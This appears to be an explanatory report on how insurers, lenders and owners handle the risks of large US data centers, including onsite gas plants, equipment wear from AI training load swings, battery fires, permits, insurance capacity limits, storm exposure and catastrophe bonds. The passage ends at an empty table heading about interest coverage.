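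Forecasts for onsite power differ widely. SemiAnalysis expects onsite plants to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028, while S&P Global expects them to meet about a quarter of new demand by 2030. SemiAnalysis sells data on these projects and was an early champion of onsite gas, so its forecast warrants some caution. An insurer assessing a single project can learn more from a signed lease and a gas contract than from either forecast. At one Texas campus, the air permit application covered 5,230 MW of equipment, but the contracted gas was enough for about 750 MW.

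### Why Delaware requires self-supply

On August 26, 2026, Delaware's governor signed House Bill 445. To protect other customers from higher bills, the law requires large energy users to supply their own power. The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026) quotes a sponsor who calls it the first such law passed by a state legislature. PJM, the region's grid operator, has named data centers as one cause of rising prices, according to WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation* (2026).

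As introduced, the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 445* (2026) required a data center to produce all its power within the state by its tenth year of operation. Legislators later amended it to allow electricity from nearby states, according to Marble's *Delaware General Assembly roundup* (2026). Some of the power must be renewable, although nuclear power counts toward that share. At least a quarter of backup power must also be renewable, or half if the site opens before it can supply all its own power.

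A data center could therefore probably comply by paying for a plant many miles away. Such a plant might help the regional grid, but it would not keep the campus running if the local power line failed. Insurers can't assume that every site covered by the law will have a power plant next to its computers.

House Bill 233, which the governor signed on the same day, gives owners a more direct reason to build onsite power plants. In a grid emergency, utilities must cut off data centers first, unless the data centers supply their own generation. According to the Delaware General Assembly summary, the bill allows an exemption for facilities that add new generation in the state. Ordinary business interruption (BI) insurance would not pay for losses from such a cutoff.

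Arshad writes that "some states" now require data centers to bring their own power, but Delaware is the only clear example so far. Pennsylvania instead offers preferential treatment on permits to projects above 25 MW that commit to the state's data center standards, according to Howland (2026), in *Pennsylvania dangles permitting carrot for data centers that bring their own power*.

### How many engines does a campus need?

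Suppose the example campus leaves the grid and needs eight equal engines to meet its 100 MW peak. Each engine is available 95% of the time, and the engines fail independently. With exactly eight engines, all eight work at once only 66% of the time (0.95⁸), so the owner needs spares.

With ten engines, the campus is short of power when three or more are out. The chance that none, one or two are out is 0.5987 + 0.3151 + 0.0746, or 98.85%. The campus is therefore short of power 1.15% of the time, or about 101 hours a year. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

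| Engines installed | Hours short of full power per year |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2,948 |
| 9 | 624 |
| 10 | 101 |
| 11 | 14 |
| 12 | 1.6 |

These hours are based on a campus that always needs its full 100 MW. Most of the shortages would be small. In about 92 of the 101 shortage hours with ten engines, exactly three engines would be out and the other seven could still supply 87.5 MW, so the tenant might only have to slow some of its computers.

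But real engines don't fail independently. They may share a control system or a maintenance crew, or contain faulty parts from the same factory. One software error could stop all 12. An underwriter who looks only at the number of spare engines will think the plant is safer than it is.

### One pipeline can matter more than a spare engine

Suppose all 12 engines burn gas from one pipeline that fails for a day every ten years. Those failures average 2.4 hours of lost power a year, more than the 1.6 hours of engine shortages. A thirteenth engine would cut the engine shortages to about 10 minutes a year but would not prevent pipeline failures. A pipeline failure also cuts off all of the campus's power at once.

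The engines and the pipeline together leave the campus short of power for about four hours a year. That is 99.95% reliability, well below the 99.999% that some owners promise.

The owner can reduce the fuel risk with a second pipeline, liquefied gas stored on site, or engines that can also burn another fuel. Holbrook and colleagues stress the difference between firm gas contracts, which commit the pipeline company to deliver a set daily amount, and interruptible ones, which let it cut deliveries when the pipeline is busy. With an interruptible contract, even a site next to a large pipeline may have no right to gas on a very cold day.

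Insurance is poorly suited to short fuel failures. If an explosion damages the pipeline, service interruption cover that includes gas may apply, but a policy with a 72-hour waiting period would not pay for a one-day failure. If the pipeline company cuts deliveries without any damage, the owner would need non-damage business interruption (NDBI) insurance that specifically lists this event.

### Machinery breakdown and the wait for a replacement

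Engines that power a campus run almost all the time, while backup generators sit idle most of the year. In Caterpillar's illustrative example, an engine needs an overhaul of its upper parts at 20,000 hours and a major overhaul at 80,000 hours. An engine that runs 8,000 hours a year reaches the first after two and a half years and the second after ten. The owner needs trained staff, spare parts and enough other engines to keep the campus powered during each overhaul.

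An off-grid plant also has to deal with its own short circuits. A short circuit causes a surge of current, which trips a circuit breaker. Holbrook and colleagues report that engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current in a fault, while batteries and fuel cells can supply roughly 1.2 to 2 times. At a site powered only by batteries and fuel cells, that may not be enough to trip an ordinary breaker, and the fault could keep heating the equipment until it catches fire.

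Equipment breakdown insurance can pay to repair a broken engine, but it may not cover the effect of running without a spare. If one of the 12 engines is out for a year, the expected shortage rises from 1.6 to 14 hours. If the other engines keep working, the owner has no business interruption claim. The tenant may still object if its lease requires a certain number of spares.

Long waits for replacement turbines make failures especially expensive. If a fire destroyed the example campus's turbines, replacements took three years and the tenant paid no rent during that time, the owner would lose $540 million. A policy that covers lost income for 24 months would leave $180 million of that uninsured, before counting the policy's waiting period.

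An owner can sometimes get a turbine sooner by buying another customer's place in the queue. Holbrook and colleagues cite one sale at 16% above the turbine's fixed price, or 46% with all costs included. At a 46% premium, a $60 million turbine would cost about $28 million more. That is less than two months of rent at the example campus, so an insurer covering both the turbine and the rent would have good reason to pay it. If different insurers cover them, the turbine's insurer could refuse the extra cost because the savings would go to the rent's insurer.

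### Swings in computing load

AI training can shorten the life of this equipment. Thousands of chips perform calculations together, then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes drops from full load to nearly idle in fractions of a second. An off-grid plant has to absorb these swings without the many other customers and generators that help absorb them on a large grid.

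In *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (August 2026), Malik reported that batteries, generators and cooling systems were malfunctioning or wearing out much sooner than expected. Amber Villegas-Williamson, a consultant at the Uptime Institute, compared it to over-revving a car. Shannon Miller, whose company Mainspring Energy works on private power systems for data centers, said half the load of a gigawatt site can switch on and off every few seconds. One swing every five seconds would be 6.3 million a year.

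Changes in load wear each type of equipment differently. A sudden change twists the shaft between a turbine and its generator, and repeated twisting can eventually crack the metal. Batteries lose capacity as they charge and discharge to smooth the load. The heat from computers rises and falls with their power use, so cooling equipment may have to speed up and slow down more often.

At Colossus 1, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Holbrook and colleagues report that these jumps were shortening the life of the turbine shafts, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries in response. Batteries can protect the turbines but take on some of the wear.

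### Sudden breakdown or ordinary wear?

Equipment breakdown policies generally cover sudden, accidental damage and exclude wear and gradual deterioration. If a battery expected to last ten years wears out after four, an insurer will almost certainly treat the loss as wear, so replacing it is a running cost, even if nobody predicted it.

A snapped shaft is harder to classify, because the owner can call it a sudden failure while the insurer blames two years of growing cracks. Some policies exclude the worn part but cover the damage it causes to other property. If a $2 million shaft breaks and wrecks an $8 million generator, the insurer might pay for the generator but not the shaft. Under that wording, the owner would probably also have a business interruption claim.

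What the owner knew could also matter. Vibration records might help the owner's claim by showing that the plant ran normally until a sudden fault, or they might show months of ignored warnings. After the August 2026 reporting, owners will find it harder to argue that the damage was unforeseeable. Before buying a policy, an owner should ask whether the insurer would treat fatigue from computing loads as wear, and whether the turbine's warranty allows such loads.

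### Battery fires

The large batteries that protect turbines are also a fire risk. In thermal runaway, a lithium-ion cell overheats and ignites, and the heat sets off the cells next to it. In *Data centre fires are increasing risk for insurers*, Brown and Severs (2026) consider this particularly dangerous inside densely packed data centers. They also warn that smoke can pollute the air and firefighting water can contaminate the surrounding land.

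A fire in a battery container far from other equipment might destroy only that container, while the same fire beside the main switchgear could stop the campus for a year. In *Powering the Future of Digital Infrastructure*, a paper for the insurance broker Brown & Brown, Parikos lists physical separation among the main things underwriters look for, and also reports that insurers often require higher deductibles, sublimits or a separate policy for batteries.

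The wording of a battery sublimit can matter more than its size. Suppose a policy has a $25 million sublimit. A battery fire destroys $15 million of batteries and spreads to a data hall, where it causes another $100 million of damage. If the sublimit applies only to the batteries, the insurer could pay for all the damage, less the deductible. If it applies to any loss caused by a battery fire, the owner receives at most $25 million.

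### Emissions and permits

Most gas plants need an air permit, and regulators look at how much a plant could emit if it ran at full power all year. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year usually faces a long federal review. Holbrook and colleagues explain that the threshold is much lower in places with poor air quality. For nitrogen oxides, it is 100 tons in Northern Virginia and 25 tons around Dallas and Houston.

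Spare engines can push a plant over these limits. Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative emission rate at which eight 12.5 MW engines could emit about 97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and 12 could emit about 145 tons. In Northern Virginia, the four spare engines would take the example campus from just below the threshold to well above it. The owner could accept a legal cap on running hours, but the plant would then have to stay within it even during a long emergency.

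Regulators may also reject a cap that leaves too little room for error. For part of Oracle's New Mexico campus, the developer first proposed a limit of 248.9 tons, which the state considered too close to the 250-ton threshold to enforce in practice. The project later switched to fuel cells, but the state's Supreme Court paused the new permit process in August 2026.

A plant can also face a legal challenge after it starts running. Mississippi let xAI run turbines at Southaven for up to 12 months without an air permit by treating them as temporary. The Star's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reports that the civil rights group NAACP has sued, accusing xAI of operating turbines unlawfully. The state has since approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines there.

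Ordinary business interruption insurance would not pay if a court ordered such a plant to stop. Howden's cover against legal challenges to permits might help an owner who bought it before the dispute began. But insurers are unlikely to cover a plant whose owner knowingly ran it without a required permit.

Climate rules could add costs later. Newsroom America cites a BloombergNEF estimate that the planned onsite gas plants could together emit 345 million metric tons of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, 152 million more than if the sites used the grid. At that level, a carbon charge of $20 a ton, for example, would cost their owners $6.9 billion a year. Property insurance does not cover a change in the law that makes a plant less profitable.

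### Harm to neighbors and other grid users

A gas explosion or battery fire can injure people outside the campus, and a plant's everyday operation can also lead to claims. In Virginia, the developer Vantage runs eight gas turbines around the clock. Some residents live only a few hundred feet away, and Cleanview reports that they compare the noise to jet engines. General liability insurance usually covers accidental injury and property damage, but it may not cover a nuisance the owner knew about. It also often excludes pollution, so an owner may need a separate pollution policy.

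In dry areas, wildfire could lead to much larger claims. Gallagher warns that data centers with their own power plants could face lawsuits like those against utilities whose equipment started fires. The risk depends heavily on the site, because a few hundred feet of underground cable is much less likely to start a wildfire than miles of overhead line.

Parikos argues that onsite plants turn data center power providers into "quasi-utilities," especially if they sell surplus electricity to the grid. A fault at such a plant could damage the utility's equipment or interrupt other customers' supply. The plant's connection agreement should state who pays for that damage, and its liability policy should cover the sale of electricity.

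### Why cover falls between two markets

Insurers usually treat power plants and data centers as separate businesses, with different underwriters, policy forms and claims experience. This works well at a normal grid-connected site because the utility insures the power plants and the data center's owner insures its building and income. An onsite plant puts both kinds of risk on one property.

Captive International's *Data centres create complex challenge with hybrid risks* (2026) reports Brown & Brown's view that data center underwriters may lack the expertise or appetite for energy risks, while energy insurers may not be set up to cover very large data centers. As a result, onsite plants can bring higher prices, stricter terms and less insurance capacity. Brown & Brown earns money by solving such problems, but the difficulty is real, because an underwriter used to inspecting data halls may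 not know how to judge a worn turbine.

An onsite power plant also concentrates more value in one place. The example campus has a $1.2 billion building and $2.5 billion of computers, and the plant adds $500 million. A fire in the switchgear connecting the plant to the data center could damage the plant and stop the data center at the same time. Swiss Re warns that insurers with separate policies may not notice this accumulation.

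### One combined policy or separate ones?

Suppose one company owns both the campus and the plant. A fire causes $80 million of damage in the engine hall but leaves the data halls untouched. The campus closes for six months and the owner loses $90 million in rent, bringing the total loss to $170 million.

With separate policies, the energy insurer pays $75 million for the plant after a $5 million deductible. The property insurer may refuse to pay for the lost rent because the fire did not damage the data halls. Service interruption cover often applies to outside utilities, so a plant the owner runs might not qualify. Even if it did, a $10 million sublimit would cap the total payment at $85 million.

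A combined policy could pay $75 million for the damage and $85 million for the rent, after a 10-day waiting period. The owner would recover $160 million without having to show which policy applied.

Combined policies have drawbacks, though. Every insurer on the program must be willing to cover both the plant and the data center, which reduces the number of possible insurers. The plant and the data center may share one limit, and a single explosion could use it up. A poor maintenance record at the plant could make insurance more expensive for the whole campus.

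Separate policies are often easier when another company owns the plant. Holbrook and colleagues describe suppliers such as VoltaGrid that sell electricity under long contracts with guaranteed uptime. The supplier can insure its engines with energy specialists while the campus owner insures the building and rent. The owner also needs business interruption cover that names the supplier's plant and has a limit large enough for a long closure, because the supplier's guarantee might repay only the cost of the missing electricity and not $15 million a month in rent.

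An owner with separate policies can reduce disputes by using the same definitions and waiting periods in both. It can also ask for a clause that requires the two groups of insurers to each pay half of a disputed loss while they argue over who owes it. A combined policy looks better for an owner who controls both the plant and the data center, as long as insurers will offer it with full limits. If they won't, two well-matched policies are safer than a combined policy whose limits are too low.

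### A plant with a grid connection

A site with both its own plant and a grid connection may be more reliable than one with the grid alone. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects planned for 99% or 99.9% reliability, with another "nine" expected when they connect to the grid. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% would cut the time without enough power from almost nine hours a year to less than one.

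Suppose the grid fails for four hours a year at the example campus, and the plant with 12 engines and one pipeline is also short of power for four hours. If the failures are independent and either source can carry the whole campus, both would be unavailable at the same time for about seven seconds a year. But a single event can disrupt both, as a winter storm in Texas did in February 2021 when it hit gas supplies and the electric grid. If such a storm stopped both supplies for one day every 20 years, the average would be about 1.2 hours a year, still much less than the four hours with either source alone.

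Staff are more likely to find faults before an emergency in a plant that runs daily than in idle backup generators. Unlike emergency diesels, the plant can also have a permit for continuous operation and a steady fuel supply, so it may be able to power the site through a blackout lasting weeks.

These benefits depend on the size of the grid connection. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center that can draw only 250 MW from the grid. If its onsite plant fails completely, the site must find 750 MW elsewhere or shut down that much load. The two supplies may also meet at one substation or switch room, where a single fire could cut off both. Insurers need to know how much power each source can deliver alone and which equipment the two share. They should also ask the owner to test switching from one source to the other under full load.

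## How insurers are limiting and expanding cover

An onsite power plant adds to the value insurers have to cover in one place, and the largest campuses are already too big to insure in full. *Data Centres at the Core* (2026), by Clyde & Co, a law firm that advises insurers, describes projects worth about $30 billion without their chips and up to $60 billion with them. Developers of these projects want coverage limits of $10 billion, but construction insurers usually provide no more than $4 billion to $4.5 billion combined.

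Other estimates of insurance capacity are much higher. In July 2026 the broker Willis said that insurers worldwide could offer up to $15 billion of cover for a large data center, according to InsuranceERM. Yet *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in November that up to half of the value of a very large campus may be uninsured.

### Why the capacity figures differ

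These estimates measure different things. ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured* quotes Sedat Kunt, who leads Marsh's US builder's risk practice. Snape (2026) interviewed James Nelson, who leads Lockton's US data center practice, for *Data center buildout pushing insurers toward reinsurance and global capacity*. The table lists their figures, those above, and one insurer's share from Snape's *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers*.

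| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About $250 million | The most Munich Re keeps for itself on one construction project |
| $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion | Limits Marsh usually arranges for the largest construction projects |
| $4 billion to $4.5 billion | Clyde & Co's usual ceiling for all construction insurers together |
| $8 billion to $9 billion | What Marsh could arrange without delay in start-up (DSU) cover |
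| Up to $15 billion | Willis's estimate of what insurers worldwide could offer |
| $15 billion to $20 billion | Nelson's estimate for the global market, counting every form of cover |

Delay in start-up (DSU) cover explains much of the range. Kunt says lost rent on a very large campus can almost equal the cost of building it, so an insurer that covers both could lose nearly twice as much on one project as an insurer that covers only construction.

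The higher estimates also seem to include insurers of operating sites. Kunt says other insurers, such as FM, take part in the separate property policies that cover the computers.

Few clients have tried to buy $15 billion or more of cover. Kunt knows of only three programs above $5 billion, and Nelson says most projects are worth far less than the $15 billion to $20 billion available. Willis's $15 billion figure is therefore an estimate of what brokers could assemble.

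Rosanes's figure of up to half of a campus being uninsured may be too low. Patricia Kwan, an analyst at S&P Global Ratings, told ENR that "only a third, maybe at best half" of a campus's value is insured, which leaves half to two thirds uninsured. ENR's summary mistakenly gives the uninsured part as a third to a half, and Rosanes may have repeated that mistake.

Kwan's range works out to $10 billion to $15 billion of insurance on a $30 billion campus. Marsh's construction programs cover a smaller share. For a $10 billion project, Kunt starts with a limit of $2.5 billion, or 25%.

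This shortage affects only the largest sites. In Insurance Business' *Data centre boom leaves hyperscalers self insuring billions, S&P says*, Delpuech of S&P Global Ratings says older, smaller data centers were far easier to insure in full. The example campus's $1.2 billion building is below Marsh's usual range, so its owner could probably buy a limit equal to the building's full value. The policy's exclusions are a bigger concern for the owner than its limit.

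### How a large program works

Suppose a broker arranges a three-layer, $2.5 billion insurance program for a $10 billion campus. The first layer pays for losses up to $500 million, the second pays the next $1 billion and the third pays the last $1 billion. Several insurers share each layer, and each takes a fixed percentage of it.

A fire that costs $900 million would use up the first layer and $400 million of the second. An insurer with 10% of the second layer would pay $40 million, and the insurers in the third would pay nothing. The third layer costs less per dollar of cover because losses reach it less often.

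One insurer usually leads by negotiating the price and wording, and the others decide whether to join on those terms. If no insurer would risk more than $250 million, the program would need at least 10 of them. A $10 billion program would need at least 40, and each refusal would matter more because few insurers would be left to ask.

Amy Iannone, who manages insurance for the builder DPR Construction, told ENR that insurers share projects in this way to avoid committing too much to any one. She also said many of the largest projects have less builder's risk cover than they are worth.

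### How engineers estimate the probable maximum loss

Insurers now base limits for these projects on the probable maximum loss from one realistic event instead of the campus's full value. Engineers typically estimate it in four steps:

1. They work out which buildings and equipment one event could damage together, given the distances and fire walls between them.
2. They choose severe but realistic events, such as a fire that burns out one hall.
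3. They estimate the repair cost and lost income for each event.
4. They take the largest total as the probable maximum loss.

Suppose the $10 billion campus has eight halls worth $1 billion each and $2 billion of shared power equipment. The table shows two possible events.

| Loss | Fire in one hall | Tornado across the campus |
|---|---|---|
| Halls | $1.0 billion (one destroyed) | $1.8 billion (three lose 60% of their value) |
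| Shared power equipment | None | $0.6 billion |
| Lost rent | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Total | $1.4 billion | $3.2 billion |

A $2.5 billion limit easily covers the fire but falls $700 million short after the tornado. Swiss Re warns about this difference, because estimates for accidents such as fires typically assume damage to all or part of one building, while a tornado can damage several. Kunt says Marsh now calculates a separate maximum loss for tornadoes.

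A limit well below the campus's full value can still be reasonable. Neither event destroys all eight halls, so raising the limit from $3.2 billion to $10 billion would add $6.8 billion of cover that the owner would probably never use.

The estimate depends heavily on how long repairs take. Clyde & Co reports waits of eight years for gas turbines and warns that such delays could exhaust policy limits for lost income. If the tornado's $0.8 billion of lost rent covers one year and replacing the power equipment takes three, the rent loss rises to $2.4 billion and the total to $4.8 billion. The shortage of power equipment can therefore make an older estimate far too low, even if the buildings haven't changed.

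The right limit also depends on who owns the campus. If the tornado has a one-in-200 chance of striking each year, the uninsured $700 million costs the owner an average of $3.5 million a year. An insurer might charge two or three times that to cover it. A technology company with large cash reserves could sensibly go without the extra cover, but a $700 million loss could bankrupt a developer with only one campus.

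### How the search for power adds storm risk

Developers often build in places with bad weather to get electricity. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Face Insurance Strain As Development Surges* quotes Garrett Johnston of Marsh, via Bisnow, as saying, "Data centers will go where the power is." Swiss Re says the need for land and renewable energy is pushing US projects into places with more natural disasters. Data centers are vulnerable to storms because their large, nearly flat roofs have many openings for pipes and cables, and much of their cooling equipment is outdoors.

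Severe tornadoes and hail hit data center sites in 155 locations over ten years, according to Rosanes. In its September research, Howden found that about 80% of the storm-hit floor space was in 20 locations.

Floor space measures how much property was in a storm's path, which may differ greatly from the cost of the damage. A place with many large data centers can rank high after one hailstorm, even if its weather is no worse than elsewhere. Ten years is also a short record for tornadoes. Howden mapped only operating sites, so its result excludes those under construction, and most of the capacity being built is outside the traditional hubs.

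Swiss Re used US Department of Energy figures for data center capacity by county, including planned sites, and a 64-year hail record. It found that more than a quarter of this capacity could be in places with at least three days of large hail a year, and about 40% in places with at least three days a year of tornadoes rated EF1 (the second-lowest of six grades) or higher.

These results describe an area's weather, so they don't give the chance of a storm hitting a particular building. Most tornado paths are narrow, so a county can have several tornadoes a year without one ever crossing a given campus. The Department of Energy also warns that many planned projects may never be completed.

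The insurer MS Amlin assessed risk by state, which is a cruder method because a high-risk state can contain low-risk sites. In Texas, for example, Dallas has far more tornadoes than El Paso. Actuarial Post's *51% of planned US data centres at risk of destructive storms* reports that MS Amlin examined more than 670 projects. About half of them, worth $670 billion, are in states with a high risk of tornadoes, large hail and severe thunderstorms. Adding other hazards, such as hurricanes and winter storms, raises the share to 56% and the value to nearly $800 billion, according to TechRadar's *56% of new US data centers*.

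Results also depend on how researchers define a dangerous place. MS Amlin says 3% of planned projects are in earthquake-prone states, while researchers at Texas A&M University say 29% of 2,660 data centers are in earthquake hot spots. The two studies cover different sites, but their definitions of danger probably explain much of the gap.

Howden's finding is the most useful of these for showing an insurer where it may already have too much business. Swiss Re's better describes future hazards. To set a price, an insurer still needs details of each building, including its roof, outdoor equipment and distance from the next hall.

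### Several policies at one address

An insurer can also have more at stake on one campus than it realizes. Nelson's example is an insurer that covers a building for one client and the chips inside it for another. Caroline St. Clair of Aon told ENR that the total insured value at one large AI campus can exceed $50 billion.

Suppose an insurer takes 5% of a $2.5 billion builder's risk program ($125 million), 5% of a $3 billion policy for the tenant's computers ($150 million) and 10% of a $500 million policy for the power plant ($50 million). Three underwriters might each consider their share acceptable, but one tornado could cost their company $325 million.

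Clusters of campuses make this worse. Swiss Re is concerned about sites within about 20 miles of each other, and describes a worst case in which a hurricane crosses Texas and damages many campuses and the infrastructure they share. MS Amlin has built a database to track its data center exposure across types of insurance, which should help it avoid taking too much risk in one place. However, MS Amlin cannot see what risks its reinsurers have accepted from other insurers.

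### New facilities and more reinsurance

Brokers have responded by setting up facilities, in which a group of insurers agrees in advance to consider or share a certain kind of risk. A client can then get a large amount of cover faster than if its broker approached each insurer separately.

Marsh has separate facilities for data centers under construction and in operation. Nimbus offers up to $2.7 billion for construction, including delay in start-up (DSU) cover (Insurance Journal, *Marsh Risk Expands Nimbus Facility for Major Data Center Projects*, 2026). Stratus, which Marsh launched in August 2026, offers up to $10 billion for operating sites (Marsh, 2026).

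Aon's program covers both construction and operation. It grew from $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion in April 2026 and to $5 billion in July (Aon, 2026). Willis and Zurich offer more than $3 billion in cover under a single policy that runs from initial funding to long-term operation, according to Data Centre Magazine.

These four limits add up to more than $20 billion, but one project could not count on that much. The same insurers may take part in several facilities, and some can refuse a particular project. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the 30 participants in Stratus will evaluate each risk individually. A client could get Stratus's full $10 billion only if enough of them agreed.

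Insurers also need reinsurance to offer larger limits. *Zurich gets $1bn reinsurance protection for data centres* (Jain, 2026) describes a quota share arrangement for construction projects, in which reinsurers take a fixed percentage of the premiums and losses. With a 60% quota share, an insurer could accept $500 million of a project and keep $200 million of the risk. Zurich is also considering forming groups with other insurers to pool capacity, according to *Zurich explores teaming up with others to meet data centre demand* (Intelligent Insurer, 2026).

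Reinsurance spreads a loss among more companies, but it can also cause risk to accumulate at the reinsurers. If ten insurers share the cover for a data center campus and all buy protection from the same reinsurer, that reinsurer may have a larger stake in the campus than any of the ten.

### Catastrophe bonds and investor funds

Investors can supply money that insurers and reinsurers don't have. In a catastrophe bond, they put money into a separate account for a fixed period. They earn interest, plus a premium from the company that wants protection. If a specified disaster happens, the company receives some or all of the money. Otherwise, investors get it back when the period ends. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes an earlier bond that paid Jamaica the full $150 million after Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025.

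Data center catastrophe bonds were still being discussed and designed in late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Data centre risk transfer news*. Joe Peiser of Aon had predicted in April that the first would appear within a year.

The closest existing bond covers cloud outages. It gives the reinsurer Hannover Re $35 million of protection if Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud has a sustained outage (Wells, 2026, *Parametrix places $35m cloud outage cat bond for Hannover Re*). That is much smaller than a $10 billion limit, but it shows that investors will take on some downtime risk.

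A data center bond would probably start with a parametric trigger, such as a tornado's path across the campus. In Insurance Insider ILS's *ILS market scopes potential for data centre risk transfer* (2026), one fund manager suggests tying the trigger to the campus's exact location, possibly with its own sensors. This would reduce basis risk, the risk that the payment doesn't match the loss.

Investors charge for that uncertainty. Insurance Insider ILS finds that parametric bonds for US hazards other than earthquakes pay investors an average of 3.5 times the expected loss, compared with 3.2 times for bonds whose payouts depend on actual losses. For a $200 million bond with an expected loss of 2% a year, or $4 million, the company buying protection would pay $14 million a year for the parametric version and $12.8 million for the other.

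The chips are especially hard to value. They and other contents now make up 50% to 75% of a data center's value, up from 30% to 50% a few years ago, and they lose value quickly. A campus may hold both new and old chips, so investors could be covering property worth much less than they were told. One fund manager declined to provide reinsurance in January 2026 partly for this reason.

Other investors are preparing to take a share of an insurer's whole portfolio. Insurance Journal's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Insurance Risk* (2026) reports that Euler ILS Partners plans a fund of about $1 billion with returns above 15%. Those returns would require more than $150 million a year from premiums and interest, before the fund's costs.

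This money may also be available only briefly. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, Euler's chief investment officer, Niklaus Hilti, ran a similar fund for oil rigs, which returned investors' money after two years. A data center needs insurance for much longer, so an owner who relied on such a fund could later have trouble renewing cover.

Howden's September argument that capital markets suit this risk therefore looks right in principle but remains unproven. Evans (2026), in *Data centre opportunity for ILS capital must be effective*, reports that Swiss Re insists the economics have to work. Willard (2026) reported on December 1, in *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures*, that speakers at an AM Best webinar made a similar point. They expect investors to be able to absorb the risk but still see problems with its price and concentration.

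### Engineering conditions

Insurers can also reduce the size of a possible loss by asking owners to build differently. In January 2026, FM revised its engineering standards for data centers, raising the recommended fire resistance of walls from one hour to two. Swiss Re reports FM's finding that fires caused 10.9% of data center losses over 15 years but 42.3% of the cost, so the average fire cost about six times as much as the average loss from other causes.

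A better wall between data halls can reduce how much insurance an owner needs. If a fire could spread between two $1 billion halls, engineers may have to count both in the probable maximum loss, but they can count only one if a wall reliably stops the fire. The wall could save the owner premiums for many years, but adding it after the building is finished would be expensive.

Willis recommends stronger wind and flood protection from the start of the design. Insurance Insider ILS reports that raising chips a few inches above the ground could greatly reduce flood losses. These measures protect property but don't prevent delays in building power lines.

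### Exclusions and new kinds of cover

Despite higher limits, policies still often exclude outages without physical damage, according to an S&P Global Ratings analysis in Carrier Management (2026). The analysis also finds that demand for insurance against broken service agreements exceeds supply.

Clyde & Co also advises insurers to include clauses on what happens when work stops, because it worries that a fall in the market could make some projects uneconomic. Such a clause might suspend cover after construction has been idle for 90 days. It could also apply to an owner who stopped work because the utility was late delivering power, so owners should negotiate an exception before construction starts.

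Some new products do cover losses without physical damage. In October 2026 the underwriter Arbol designed parametric insurance for government bans on data center construction (Evans, 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for gov-imposed data center construction moratoriums*). A ban is easier to insure this way than a late grid connection because it has an official date and the developer has less control over it. Insurers would still face the risk that developers buy the cover only where a ban already looks likely.

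### Are prices rising?

CRE Daily reports rising premiums. A client's premium can rise because the insurer has raised its price for the same risk, or because the client's campus is worth more. For example, if a $1 billion site costs $2 million a year to insure and a $2 billion site costs $4 million, the rate is 0.2% for both.

Past claims give insurers little reason to raise prices sharply. Zurich's *Data centres* says claims on construction projects have so far been low compared with premiums. But those results come mostly from smaller and simpler sites. Kunt thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but would then look harder at prices and terms. Swiss Re estimates that natural disasters could cause a loss of nearly $10 billion at a single site.

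Owners also resist paying more. Kwan says investors are sensitive to the cost of insurance before a project earns any money. So part of the value is uninsured because owners who could buy more cover do not think it is worth the price.

### Are insurers holding projects back?

*Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) describes skeptical insurers as the latest difficulty for developers. TechRadar reports that MS Amlin's research also suggests insurers could soon limit the growth of AI. A developer that cannot get enough cover may have to build in smaller phases, choose a safer site or find an owner willing to bear more risk.

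In July, Willis warned of the opposite problem, over-insurance. Jimenez-Sanchez (2026), in *Willis urges data centre sector to rethink insurance buying*, reports that the broker advises basing policy limits on realistic losses instead of market conventions. Alastair Swift, a senior executive at Willis, argues that a bigger policy doesn't always give the buyer better protection.

Willis is right that a $10 billion limit is too high when the worst realistic loss is $3.2 billion. In many cases a lender has asked for the higher limit. But setting the limit from a loss estimate works only if the estimate is good, and the newest campuses have little loss history to check it against. An owner should test how the estimate changes if a tornado hits an extra building or a turbine takes three years to replace.

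There is stronger evidence that insurers are making construction more expensive and leaving owners with more risk than that they are stopping it. Iannone says insurers want to take part in these projects and have gone beyond their usual procedures to do so. Kunt says some owners can get $5 billion or $6 billion of cover and describes the risk they keep as "calculated". Late grid connections, scarce equipment and permit disputes have delayed far more projects than insurance has.

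Insurers are more restrictive about covering income lost to power problems. Marsh can arrange more than twice as much cover when a project doesn't need delay in start-up (DSU) insurance, and ordinary DSU insurance wouldn't pay if the utility supplied power late. A developer can therefore have a larger property limit than it needs but almost no protection if the electricity doesn't arrive.

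## How lenders and investors are responding

Data center owners usually repay their construction loans from rent, and in many leases the rent starts only when the site has power. Lenders therefore have nearly as much reason as owners to care about power delays and which losses insurance would cover.

### What a year without power costs

Suppose the example campus costs $1.2 billion to build. The owner puts in $360 million and borrows the other $840 million, or 70%, at 7%, so interest is about $59 million a year, or $4.9 million a month. That rate is realistic for 2026. Fleet Data Centers, a developer, raised $4.6 billion at 6.5% for a 230 MW site in Nevada, and Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) reports that investors wanted more than 7% to finance a Texas campus for Meta.

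In a normal year the campus collects $180 million in rent, about three times the interest. If power arrives a year late and rent doesn't start until then, the owner collects nothing that year and still owes $59 million in interest. A reserve holding six months of interest would pay half of that, and the owner would have to find the other $29 million or default. If the lender instead agreed to add the whole year's interest to the loan, the debt would grow to about $899 million, or 75% of the construction cost.

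Owners often borrow through a special-purpose company that owns only the one project. If the company defaults, lenders can usually take the campus but not the parent company's other assets, and a finished building without electricity may be worth much less than $840 million.

The table shows how much of the interest insurance could pay under the policy terms from the earlier examples, if each problem lasts a year and the tenant pays no rent.

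| Cause | Likely insurance payment | Months of interest it would cover |
|---|---|---|
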